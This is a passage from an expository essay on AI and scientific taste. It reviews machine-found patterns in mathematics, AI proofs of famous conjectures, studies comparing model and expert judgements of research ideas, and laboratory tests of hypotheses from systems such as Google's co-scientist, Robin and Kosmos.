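where σ is the signature and c is the same constant for every knot with this kind of geometry. Mathematicians cared because the theorem connects two subjects. The slope comes from three-dimensional geometry, while the signature carries information about surfaces in four dimensions that have the knot as their edge.

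Murmurations are a pattern in elliptic curves, which are equations such as $y^2=x^3+x+1$. For each prime p, number theorists count the solutions using only remainders after division by p, add one for a "point at infinity", and subtract the total from p + 1 to get $a_p$. The equation above has eight solutions for p = 5, so $a_5 = 6-9=-3$. A curve's rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov had found that machine-learning programs could predict the rank from the values of $a_p$. In *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022), they averaged $a_p$ over many curves of the same rank and similar complexity. The averages rose and fell in waves as p increased, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 were roughly mirror images.

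Nina Zubrilina proved that such waves occur for modular forms, a larger family that includes the forms corresponding to elliptic curves, and found a formula for their shape. As of 2025, Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland's formula for elliptic curves themselves was still a conjecture. Number theorists were surprised that nobody had seen the waves in data they had studied for decades, and they soon found similar ones in other families.

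*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes the number theorist Bryan Birch's test for whether a machine-assisted discovery is significant. The discovery should be automatic, interpretable by people, and substantial enough for experts to work on. Murmurations meet the last two conditions but not the first, because people decided what to average and plot. The third condition can't help us choose among new conjectures, because no expert has worked on them yet.

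### When proofs are plentiful

AI systems now prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed the result and that a 76,000-line version appeared five days after the first. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, lists two other results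 from 2026. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean in eleven days.

Mathematicians had chosen these problems long before. Proving or disproving them takes great ability, but it doesn't show that a system can choose a good problem itself.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that proofs produced in bulk can miss the purposes of mathematics. In the past, work on a hard problem also tended to produce new techniques, train students and eventually lead to textbooks, so mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of progress. Tao expects this measure to fail under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A system can optimise for solutions without producing the other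 benefits.

Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting the community to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory. AI speeds up the early stages most, so proofs will accumulate faster than they can go through the later ones. Better writing only partly helps, because text that makes every step look equally easy hides where the difficulty was. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

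This rule undervalues some proofs that nobody can explain. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of the hypothesis would establish those theorems even if nobody understood the proof. But few conjectures have so many known consequences, and a proof of an obscure one may have little value unless people learn something from it.

The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July 2026 that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) replies that AI's proofs don't justify this prediction, because proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics. That is a fair objection to inferring that AI will propose good conjectures because it can prove theorems, but it gives no reason to think AI can't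 learn to propose them.

### Does any measure predict later use?

Measures of how interesting a theorem is can predict which theorems mathematicians will single out, but they only weakly predict which will be used later. Gangloff tested these measures on Mathlib, a large library of theorems in Lean. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a theorem that mathematicians had singled out higher than one from the same subfield that they had not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

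| Method | Marked as a main result | On a curated list | Given a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features of the statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Model judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features plus the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

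The first row is close to Wang's idea of a deep theorem. It does better than chance but worse than a combination of features. Adding how often later theorems used a result did not improve the predictions.

Gangloff then looked at which results later papers cited, using 4,244 papers with both cited and uncited results. The features scored 0.569, the judge 0.591 and the two together 0.601. The authors' own choices scored higher, at 0.625. These were whether to put a result in the introduction and whether to call it a theorem, a lemma or something else. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, and putting a result in the introduction may itself attract them. Nobody has shown that an AI system's choice of results for an introduction would be as informative.

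Conjectures are harder to judge than theorems because they have no proofs to measure. In ordinary papers, features of the statement alone scored only 0.529 at identifying the results that authors put in their introductions, while the judge scored 0.669. The features were also poor at distinguishing a valued theorem from duller variants that a language model had written. Without clues from the surrounding text, they ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance. For definitions, later use was a better guide to value than form, and form did not predict use.

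Gangloff suggests applying the same approach to other sciences, but the approach's most informative features would not carry over, because a hypothesis about a drug has no proof. Standards of truth also differ between fields. Colton and colleagues note that a pattern that holds in 90% of cases would be noteworthy in the physical sciences but probably uninteresting in pure mathematics.

The Dalmatian heuristic carries over better. Graffiti also made conjectures about fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. Larson reports that one of these conjectures led him and Fajtlowicz to find that a low independence number was the best known predictor of a fullerene's stability. With measured data, the heuristic would need a margin for error, or a formula could pass by fitting the noise in a single measurement. It would reject the proposal that an allergy tablet slows vision loss in glaucoma,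 because that proposal explains no known patient's results better than existing theories do. But it would also reject a good hypothesis if none of the evidence for it had been collected yet.

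## Can experts or other models pick out the good ideas in advance?

Experts' first impressions of research ideas have been a poor guide to how the ideas turn out. Models that learn from earlier experiments do better, but researchers have shown this only in AI research, where many experiments take only hours and failures leave records. How good an expert or model seems at picking ideas also depends on whether its choices are compared with experts' ratings, with later attention such as citations, or with what happens when someone carries out the idea.

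### Hypotheses from scientists' own papers

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate machine-proposed hypotheses about puzzles from their own recent preprints. A language model extracted each preprint's puzzle, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background that revealed those hypotheses, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from what remained. Each scientist received five hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to pursue it. After excluding careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, mainly in biology and medicine.

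The models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that an expected effect or relation is absent. Researchers had proposed one in 0.8% of their papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had proposed one, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suspect that the training text is the cause, because journals seldom publish null results. The comparison is not quite even, since researchers often know their preliminary results when they write down a hypothesis, but the gap remained when the models could read the paper's introduction or search the web. A system with this tendency will seldom suggest that a treatment doctors already use does nothing, although such a result could matter more than another possible treatment.

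Scientists preferred hypotheses they thought were probably true. In a statistical model of their willingness to pursue an idea, probability had a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and more feasible but less novel. This caution can be sensible for someone with only one grant to spend. It was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment can be expensive, and weakest in the social sciences.

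Senior scientists were less willing than others to pursue the machine hypotheses, whether the researchers measured seniority by citations, publications or length of career. Yet highly cited scientists did not rate the hypotheses as any less novel, feasible or probable. Everyone knew the hypotheses came from AI, so senior scientists may have distrusted the source, or they may have had fuller research plans. Their reluctance is therefore weak evidence against the ideas.

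Nobody tested these hypotheses, so the survey can't tell us whether the ones that scientists rated as probable were more often true.

### What group leaders find interesting

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) studied the broader question of whether experienced scientists find machine suggestions interesting at all. Their system, SciMuse, uses GPT-4 and a network of scientific concepts to suggest joint projects for two researchers. Two concepts in the network are linked if they appear together in at least one of 58 million papers. At Germany's Max Planck Society, 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 suggestions from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average rating was 2.40. The most common rating was 1, which 37% of the suggestions received, while 25% received a 4 or 5.

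Ideas written by people scored about as low in a small comparison. Seven PhD students wrote ideas for six of the group leaders, who gave them an average rating of 2.47. The same leaders gave GPT-4's ideas 2.50 and GPT-5.2's 2.58, differences too small to show that any source was better. But the students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so this was not a demanding standard for the models.

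Simple features of a suggestion partly predicted whether people would find it interesting. Suggestions built on concepts with many links to others tended to get lower ratings. So did projects that paired researchers from distant subjects, although this may only mean that people prefer ideas close to their own work. A small neural network that was given such features, but not the text of the suggestions, ranked an interesting suggestion above an uninteresting one 63% of the time. GPT-4o, which was given the suggestions and the titles of the group leader's papers, did so 67% of the time. Group leaders had rated about half of the neural network's top five choices 4 or 5, twice the usual share.

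### Model judges

People who generate thousands of ideas would like a model to rate them. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same questions and scale as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question, even when the model could search the web. At a correlation of 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

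The model judges rated almost every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. In signal detection terms, the models had a low threshold and poor sensitivity to whatever the scientists were responding to. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale.

They also rated machine hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The survey contains no expert ratings that support this preference. A pipeline in which one model proposes ideas and another selects the most novel could therefore favour machine ideas for reasons unrelated to their quality.

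Training on expert ratings improved the agreement. Bao and colleagues took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently and trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which one the scientist preferred. The model learns a score s for each hypothesis so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. On pairs held back from training, a version for biology agreed with the scientists 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The trained models beat the strongest existing judges by up to 27%, and by 14 percentage points on average.

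The trained models also scored above 61%, the share of pairs on which reviewers of conference papers agree with each other. But those reviewers were comparing finished papers, many of them in other fields, so this doesn't show that the models predict a scientist's ratings better than a colleague would. Predicting each rating is also a separate skill. A model trained only on novelty was right about feasibility between 41% and 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

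A well-written idea can mislead a judge that sees only the text. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, used 26 pairs of ideas, each with a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no results to support its choice.

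In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank human judgement and model opinion near the bottom among ways to verify a result, far below formal proofs and physical experiments. Only 38% of the 24 automated research systems they examined reported any method for checking whether an idea was new.

### Ratings before and after the work

Human reviewers also rated a model's ideas too highly in the most direct test of first impressions. In an earlier study, experts in natural-language processing (the branch of AI that deals with language) and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each produced research ideas about new ways to prompt language models. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from preferred the machine's. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, assigned at random within topics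 they had chosen; 24 of the ideas came from the model and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing whose ideas they were.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
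| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas fell by between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, while the human ideas fell only on the overall score. The AI ideas' lead before the work and their larger fall afterwards were both statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas' lead after the work was not significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once. It was significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score when they counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence. So the study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

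Poor execution does not seem to explain the fall. Reviewers gave both groups similar marks for code quality and for how closely the work followed the original idea. The researchers changed about three details per project, such as a dataset or a prompt, but not the central method.

The first reviewers mostly failed to foresee whether the methods would work. Many assumed they would, and one wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". They also rarely mentioned missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements or doubts about whether a method would work elsewhere. Later reviewers, who saw the finished experiments, noticed these problems.

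Some AI proposals also included work that was impractical to carry out. One called for recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the rater instead, which a later reviewer criticised. Researchers replaced human raters with a model in six projects based on AI proposals and in none based on human proposals. Leaving out those six did not change the main results.

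A failed experiment doesn't make an idea less original, so it is odd that the novelty scores fell. The later reviewers may have known more of the related work, or their disappointment with the results may have affected their other scores. In either case, part of the original novelty score reflected something other than originality.

Within each group, early scores were also poor predictors of later ones. For AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after the work was −0.02 for novelty, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. For human ideas, the correlations were −0.08, 0.02 and 0.21. With so few projects, none of these differs clearly from zero, and scores from a handful of reviewers are noisy, which weakens any correlation. The results are consistent with a modest link between early and later scores, but not a strong one.

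### Learning from past experiments

A judge can also learn from results instead of opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs to predict which method had performed better on most of the tests, and gave it a tool for searching older papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did little better than chance.

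Experts did no better than chance either. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained model. Even the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, averaged 60.0%. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair, so they might have done better with more time. Unlike the model, they were often misled by mathematical complexity and chose the more mathematical idea when it was the one that failed.

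The trained model was also tested on unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' project, half of which came from an AI system. It correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is weak evidence.

Records of similar experiments can help a model predict which ideas will work more than extra reasoning does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used 2,653 recorded attempts to improve AI systems, for instance by changing the training data or the learning rate. Claude Opus 5 ranked changes it had not seen by how much it expected them to help. Across five settings, its average rank correlation with the real results was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning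 effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test. They can also mislead. One change had improved most of the systems in the records, so a simple method that looks for similar past cases predicted it would help another system. But that system already used a version of the same technique, and the change made it worse. Claude had predicted this result almost exactly from general knowledge alone.

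The newest models are also good at choosing which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same kind of AI research problems. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate coding agent did the programming. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is a different skill from judging an idea on paper, because the model could adjust its plan after every result.

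Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasts separately, on 1,173 experiments. Always predicting the previous experiment's score would give an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation alone makes the lowest possible error at least about 0.21. The best models had closed about half of that gap. But models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

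All three studies concern AI research, where a laboratory can collect thousands of results in a few months, including the failures. A glaucoma drug may need a year-long trial, and a model that learns only from published trials will have too few examples of trials that found no effect.

### Predicting citations

Citations are much easier to collect than experimental results. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, with one paper clearly more cited than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 without this training. The trained model did about as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training pairs. It also picked the paper with the higher review score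 in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference, and the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs in another set.

These figures don't measure how well the model would judge an untested idea, because an abstract usually includes what the researchers found. Also, citations measure attention, whatever the reason for it. Each correction that physicists publish of Hsu's paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics adds to the paper's citation count.

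Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose ideas that the first would rate highly. Three other language models, used as judges, picked its ideas over those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the test measured only whether the judges agreed with a model trained on citations. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an idea generator in a similar way. Its ideas had higher estimated impact than past ideas with the same research goal, but estimating an idea's later citations does not test the idea itself.

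Ideas that are expected to attract more citations can interest experts less. In the SciMuse study, group leaders gave an average interest rating of 2.35 to suggestions combining concepts that a neural network predicted would attract many citations, and 2.45 to suggestions built on random pairs of concepts. That difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but using concepts that already had many citations raised the predictions and lowered the interest ratings. This needn't conflict with the close match Tong and colleagues found between citations and review scores. Their reviewers assessed finished papers, while the group leaders rated how much suggestions interested them, and specialists may find little that surprises them in a popular topic.

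### A fair standard for unfamiliar ideas?

Agreement with experts is a fair standard if the aim is to predict which ideas scientists will take up. It is a weaker standard for finding ideas that are true, because errors build up along the chain from model to expert to result. Suppose that scores and outcomes follow bell curves, and a funder picks the top tenth of ideas by a score that has a correlation r with the outcome. The chosen ideas will be better than average by about

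$$1.75\,r \text{ standard deviations}.$$

In Si and colleagues' study, the early effectiveness scores for AI ideas had a correlation of 0.17 with the later ones, which would give an advantage of 0.30. If the funder replaces the experts with a model judge that has a correlation of 0.35 with them and no other information about the outcome, the judge's correlation with the outcome is 0.35 × 0.17, or about 0.06, and the advantage falls to 0.10. These figures come from different fields and only illustrate the problem. A model trained directly on results doesn't rely on the experts' scores.

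Experts also prefer ideas that resemble what they know. A model trained on their ratings will learn this preference, and Bao and colleagues warn that it would need retraining as a field's standards change. In 1978 such a model would probably have rejected McKay's equation, as most mathematicians did. It would also have correctly rejected Eddington's theory. Familiar hypotheses may well be true more often, since they build on results that have already held up. The preference does harm only if experts mark unfamiliar ideas down more than is justified, given their lower chance of success and their possible value.

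No study has measured whether they do. The models that predict experimental results don't answer the question, because their successes also come from familiar kinds of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model examine 540 of the solutions submitted by AI systems, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either.

To measure the bias, researchers would have to carry out both familiar and unfamiliar ideas, including ones that experts had rated low. Si and colleagues assigned ideas without regard to their scores, but their 43 projects were too few to detect a modest correlation between early ratings and results. Researchers would need about 190 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. At 103 hours each, those projects would take nearly 20,000 hours, and comparing familiar with unfamiliar ideas would take more.

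## How have machine proposals fared when tested?

Several machine-proposed hypotheses have passed laboratory tests, but most of those tests used cells or tissue grown in a dish. Researchers rarely report how many other proposals failed or were never tested. That number is also missing for the best-known idea from a systematic search of the literature, Don Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

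### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up, usually in the cold. Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out. He found the link in 1986 by comparing the titles of medical papers. His method connects two subjects, A and C, that no paper discusses together, by way of a concept B that has separate links to each. *EpiphaNet* reconstructs the search:

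1. Swanson looked up papers on Raynaud's syndrome (A). A few reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and that their red cells did not change shape easily.
2. He took these properties of blood as the linking concept (B) and searched for papers about them whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of those papers reported that dietary fish oil (C) makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
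4. He inferred that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that patients' platelets tend to clump together and that an ingredient of fish oil reduces clumping.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in 1989 on 32 patients, who took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. Fish oil delayed attacks in people with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not in people with the secondary form. In the primary group, 5 of the 11 patients who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the cold test, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil.

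Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers on the subject. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and one reported no significant effect in patients with mixed cryoglobulinemia, a disease that can cause Raynaud's. That result agrees with the trial, since these patients have the secondary form of Raynaud's. But a single trial of 32 people is weak evidence for the method's most famous success.

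Wren also shows how many similar links remain untested. He built a network of 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other terms from 12.9 million medical records, and joined two terms if any record mentioned both. Of the roughly 6.4 billion possible pairs, only 10.9 million, or 0.2%, were linked directly. Most of the others were linked indirectly, because some terms connect to nearly everything. "Blood", for example, appeared in 17.5% of the records.

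Fish oil ranked 1,025th on the Raynaud's list when Wren ordered terms by the number of intermediates they shared with the syndrome, and 1,512th when he gave more weight to specific intermediates. Magnesium, which Swanson had proposed for migraine, ranked 166th and 458th on the migraine list by the same two methods. Both lists included connections that researchers already knew about. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a closer reconstruction that used only records from before 1986. The reconstruction produced 1,852 possible linking concepts for Raynaud's, of which 4% to 8% were useful, depending on the ranking rule. Fish oil ranked 141st or 128th without filtering and 45th with the best filters. The developers of those filters knew which answer they were looking for.

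The best part of Swanson's argument is that fish oil makes blood thinner, while Raynaud's patients have thicker blood. Counting shared terms ignores these opposite effects. The imaginary proposal about an allergy tablet and glaucoma had no such argument, and anyone could have seen this difference before the trial. But nobody has counted how many other treatments with an equally good argument would fail.

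### Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring

Google's AI co-scientist uses agents built on Gemini models to propose hypotheses, criticise and revise them, and compare them in a tournament that gives each one an Elo rating, like a chess player's. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratings rose with computing time across 203 research goals, but the system produced those ratings by judging its own ideas. In a small test, experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 problems, with 1 as the best rank. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5.

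In its first laboratory test, on acute myeloid leukaemia (a blood cancer), the system suggested existing drugs and scientists chose which to test. Several killed leukaemia cells in a dish at concentrations that patients could receive. Because the scientists made the final selection, we can't tell how much the system's judgement contributed without knowing how well their own suggestions would have done.

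*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares drug targets proposed by the co-scientist with targets chosen by a researcher. The team asked the co-scientist how epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without altering DNA sequence, contribute to liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. It suggested blocking three types of protein. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, chose two other targets from the literature. The team then tested drugs against all five on human liver organoids, small clusters of liver tissue grown from stem cells, while adding a signalling protein that causes scarring.

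| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-scientist | 1 | Blocked scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-scientist | 3 | All three blocked scarring |
| DNMT1 | Co-scientist | 1 | No benefit, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Scientist | 1 | No benefit |
| SMARCA2/4 | Scientist | 1 | No benefit |

The system was right about two of its three targets and Peltz about neither of his. If two of the five targets work and the system had picked its three at random, it would have included both with a probability of

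$$\binom{3}{2}\Big/\binom{5}{2} = \frac{3}{10}.$$

So luck could easily explain the difference. The study also compares the system with only one scientist.

The successful HDAC drug, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they cite earlier experiments in which it made scar-forming liver cells less active in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Peltz's choice of EZH2 had similar support, because drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. Earlier positive results in animals therefore did not distinguish the target that worked from the one that failed.

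Either drug may also affect patients differently than it affected the organoids, which lack the immune cells that play an important part in liver disease. Guan and colleagues note that many fibrosis drugs have looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients, though they attribute this partly to laboratory models that were worse than theirs.

### How DNA travels between bacteria

In its most famous success, the co-scientist proposed an answer that a laboratory already had. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, of Imperial College London, study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect them. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to bacteria. These pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, can make their own heads but not tails. Each tail can attach to only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs are found in many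 species.

Penadés's team had worked on the puzzle for years before solving it. An infected cell bursts and releases tailless heads full of cf-PICI DNA. Outside the cell, the heads pick up loose tails from various phages, and each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria.

The researchers gave the co-scientist the question and some background, including a paper they published in 2023, but none of their unpublished results. They had kept the discovery secret because they wanted to patent it. Within two days the system returned five ranked hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top one matched the laboratory's finding that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages. The system also recommended studying the adapter and the connector, two proteins that join a head to a tail. The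 laboratory's genetic experiments had already identified both as important.

Much of the answer had already been published. The 2023 paper described cf-PICIs taking tails from phages, although the team then thought this happened only inside an infected cell. According to the blog post *ay ay ay ai*, the laboratory knew that phages supplied the tails but could not yet explain the wide range of hosts. Biologists had known for decades that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect. They had also made working particles by mixing heads from one defective phage with tails from another.

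Penadés and Costa discussed these doubts in an interview that Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* reproduces. Penadés agreed that the pieces were available and said the system had only connected them. But he and his colleagues had the same pieces for years without connecting them, because they assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell already has a tail. He also said that other AI systems given the same input did not find the answer. These are good replies to the charge that the system merely looked the answer up, but they don't show that it understood the mechanism. It never proposed that heads and tails meet outside the cell, and Penadés said that when the researchers asked it how the particles could form, "the reply was crap".

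His team's own approach had been slower, but it gave them evidence. A student took a strain of *E. coli* with several dormant phages in its DNA and deleted the phages one at a time. Removing one stopped the cf-PICI from spreading, although it still copied and packaged itself. The team realised that one phage could activate the cf-PICI while another supplied its tails.

The system may have succeeded partly because it overlooked the assumption that had misled the experts. But most things that specialists take for granted are right, so a system that ignores them will usually produce false proposals. One success is not enough to estimate how often overlooking an assumption helps. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) predicted that such claims would lead to disputes over novelty and credit, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as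 new and important.

The choice of question matters too. Costa's laboratory first asked the system how bacteria begin conjugation, the process in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. The problem was about 70 years old. The system offered five hypotheses, and the researchers estimated that checking the best one would take many months. Penadés then suggested using a question whose answer they already knew. He explained in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they decided to give the system the questions behind their own experiments.

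This test is a fast and fair way to check one answer, provided the answer has not leaked. It is weaker evidence of how the system would do on open problems, because nobody knows whether the literature contains what those problems require. Penadés called his puzzle "the perfect system to test" because everything needed to solve it was in the literature. The test also gives only slight support to the system's ranking, since the system put the right hypothesis first of five and a random ranking would do the same 20% of the time.

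Another of the system's hypotheses, that cf-PICIs might spread by conjugation, may also prove fruitful. The team had never considered it because they thought these elements travelled only with phages. The laboratory has started to investigate.

### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, went through more than one round of experiments. Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* describes Robin and the co-scientist as assistants that can generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. In a 2025 preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the tests on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the data.

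A laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK did well in the first round. Robin then proposed ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, and it also increased the clearing of debris. In a further experiment that Robin suggested, a gene that helps cells remove fats was more active. This is stronger evidence than a single lucky match, because the first result led to a prediction about a different drug. But the experiments only compared treated cells with untreated ones, so they don't show whether Robin's drugs work better than ones eye specialists would pick, or whether ripasudil preserves sight.

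Kosmos, a later system from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, looks for discoveries in a dataset the user supplies. In a run of up to 12 hours, it alternates between analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses, then writes a report that cites code or a paper for each statement. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from three of its reports.

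| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretive synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements combine results into an interpretation, so they are the closest of the three types to a hypothesis. Kosmos also got them wrong most often. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the overall accuracy of 79.4% is a poor guide to whether a hypothesis from Kosmos is right, because most of the statements it covers concern calculations and citations.

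Mitchener and colleagues also highlight seven discoveries. Three of them reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs, the same kind of evidence as in Penadés's case. They present the other four as new. Because they selected the seven, these examples show what Kosmos can do but not how often it does it.

### Hypotheses that people would not have reached

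Sourati and Evans looked for ideas that scientists were unlikely to have. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), they built a network that included researchers as well as the materials, diseases and other topics in their papers. If many researchers have worked on both a material and a property, or have colleagues who have, somebody will probably connect the two soon. Including researchers improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% over methods that used only the content of papers.

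Sourati and Evans then reversed the preference, using the model to look for pairs that seemed related in content but that few researchers were in a position to connect. They call these "alien" hypotheses. They scored them using theoretical measures, such as calculated electrical properties for materials. By these scores, many ideas stayed promising even when people were unlikely to find them soon.

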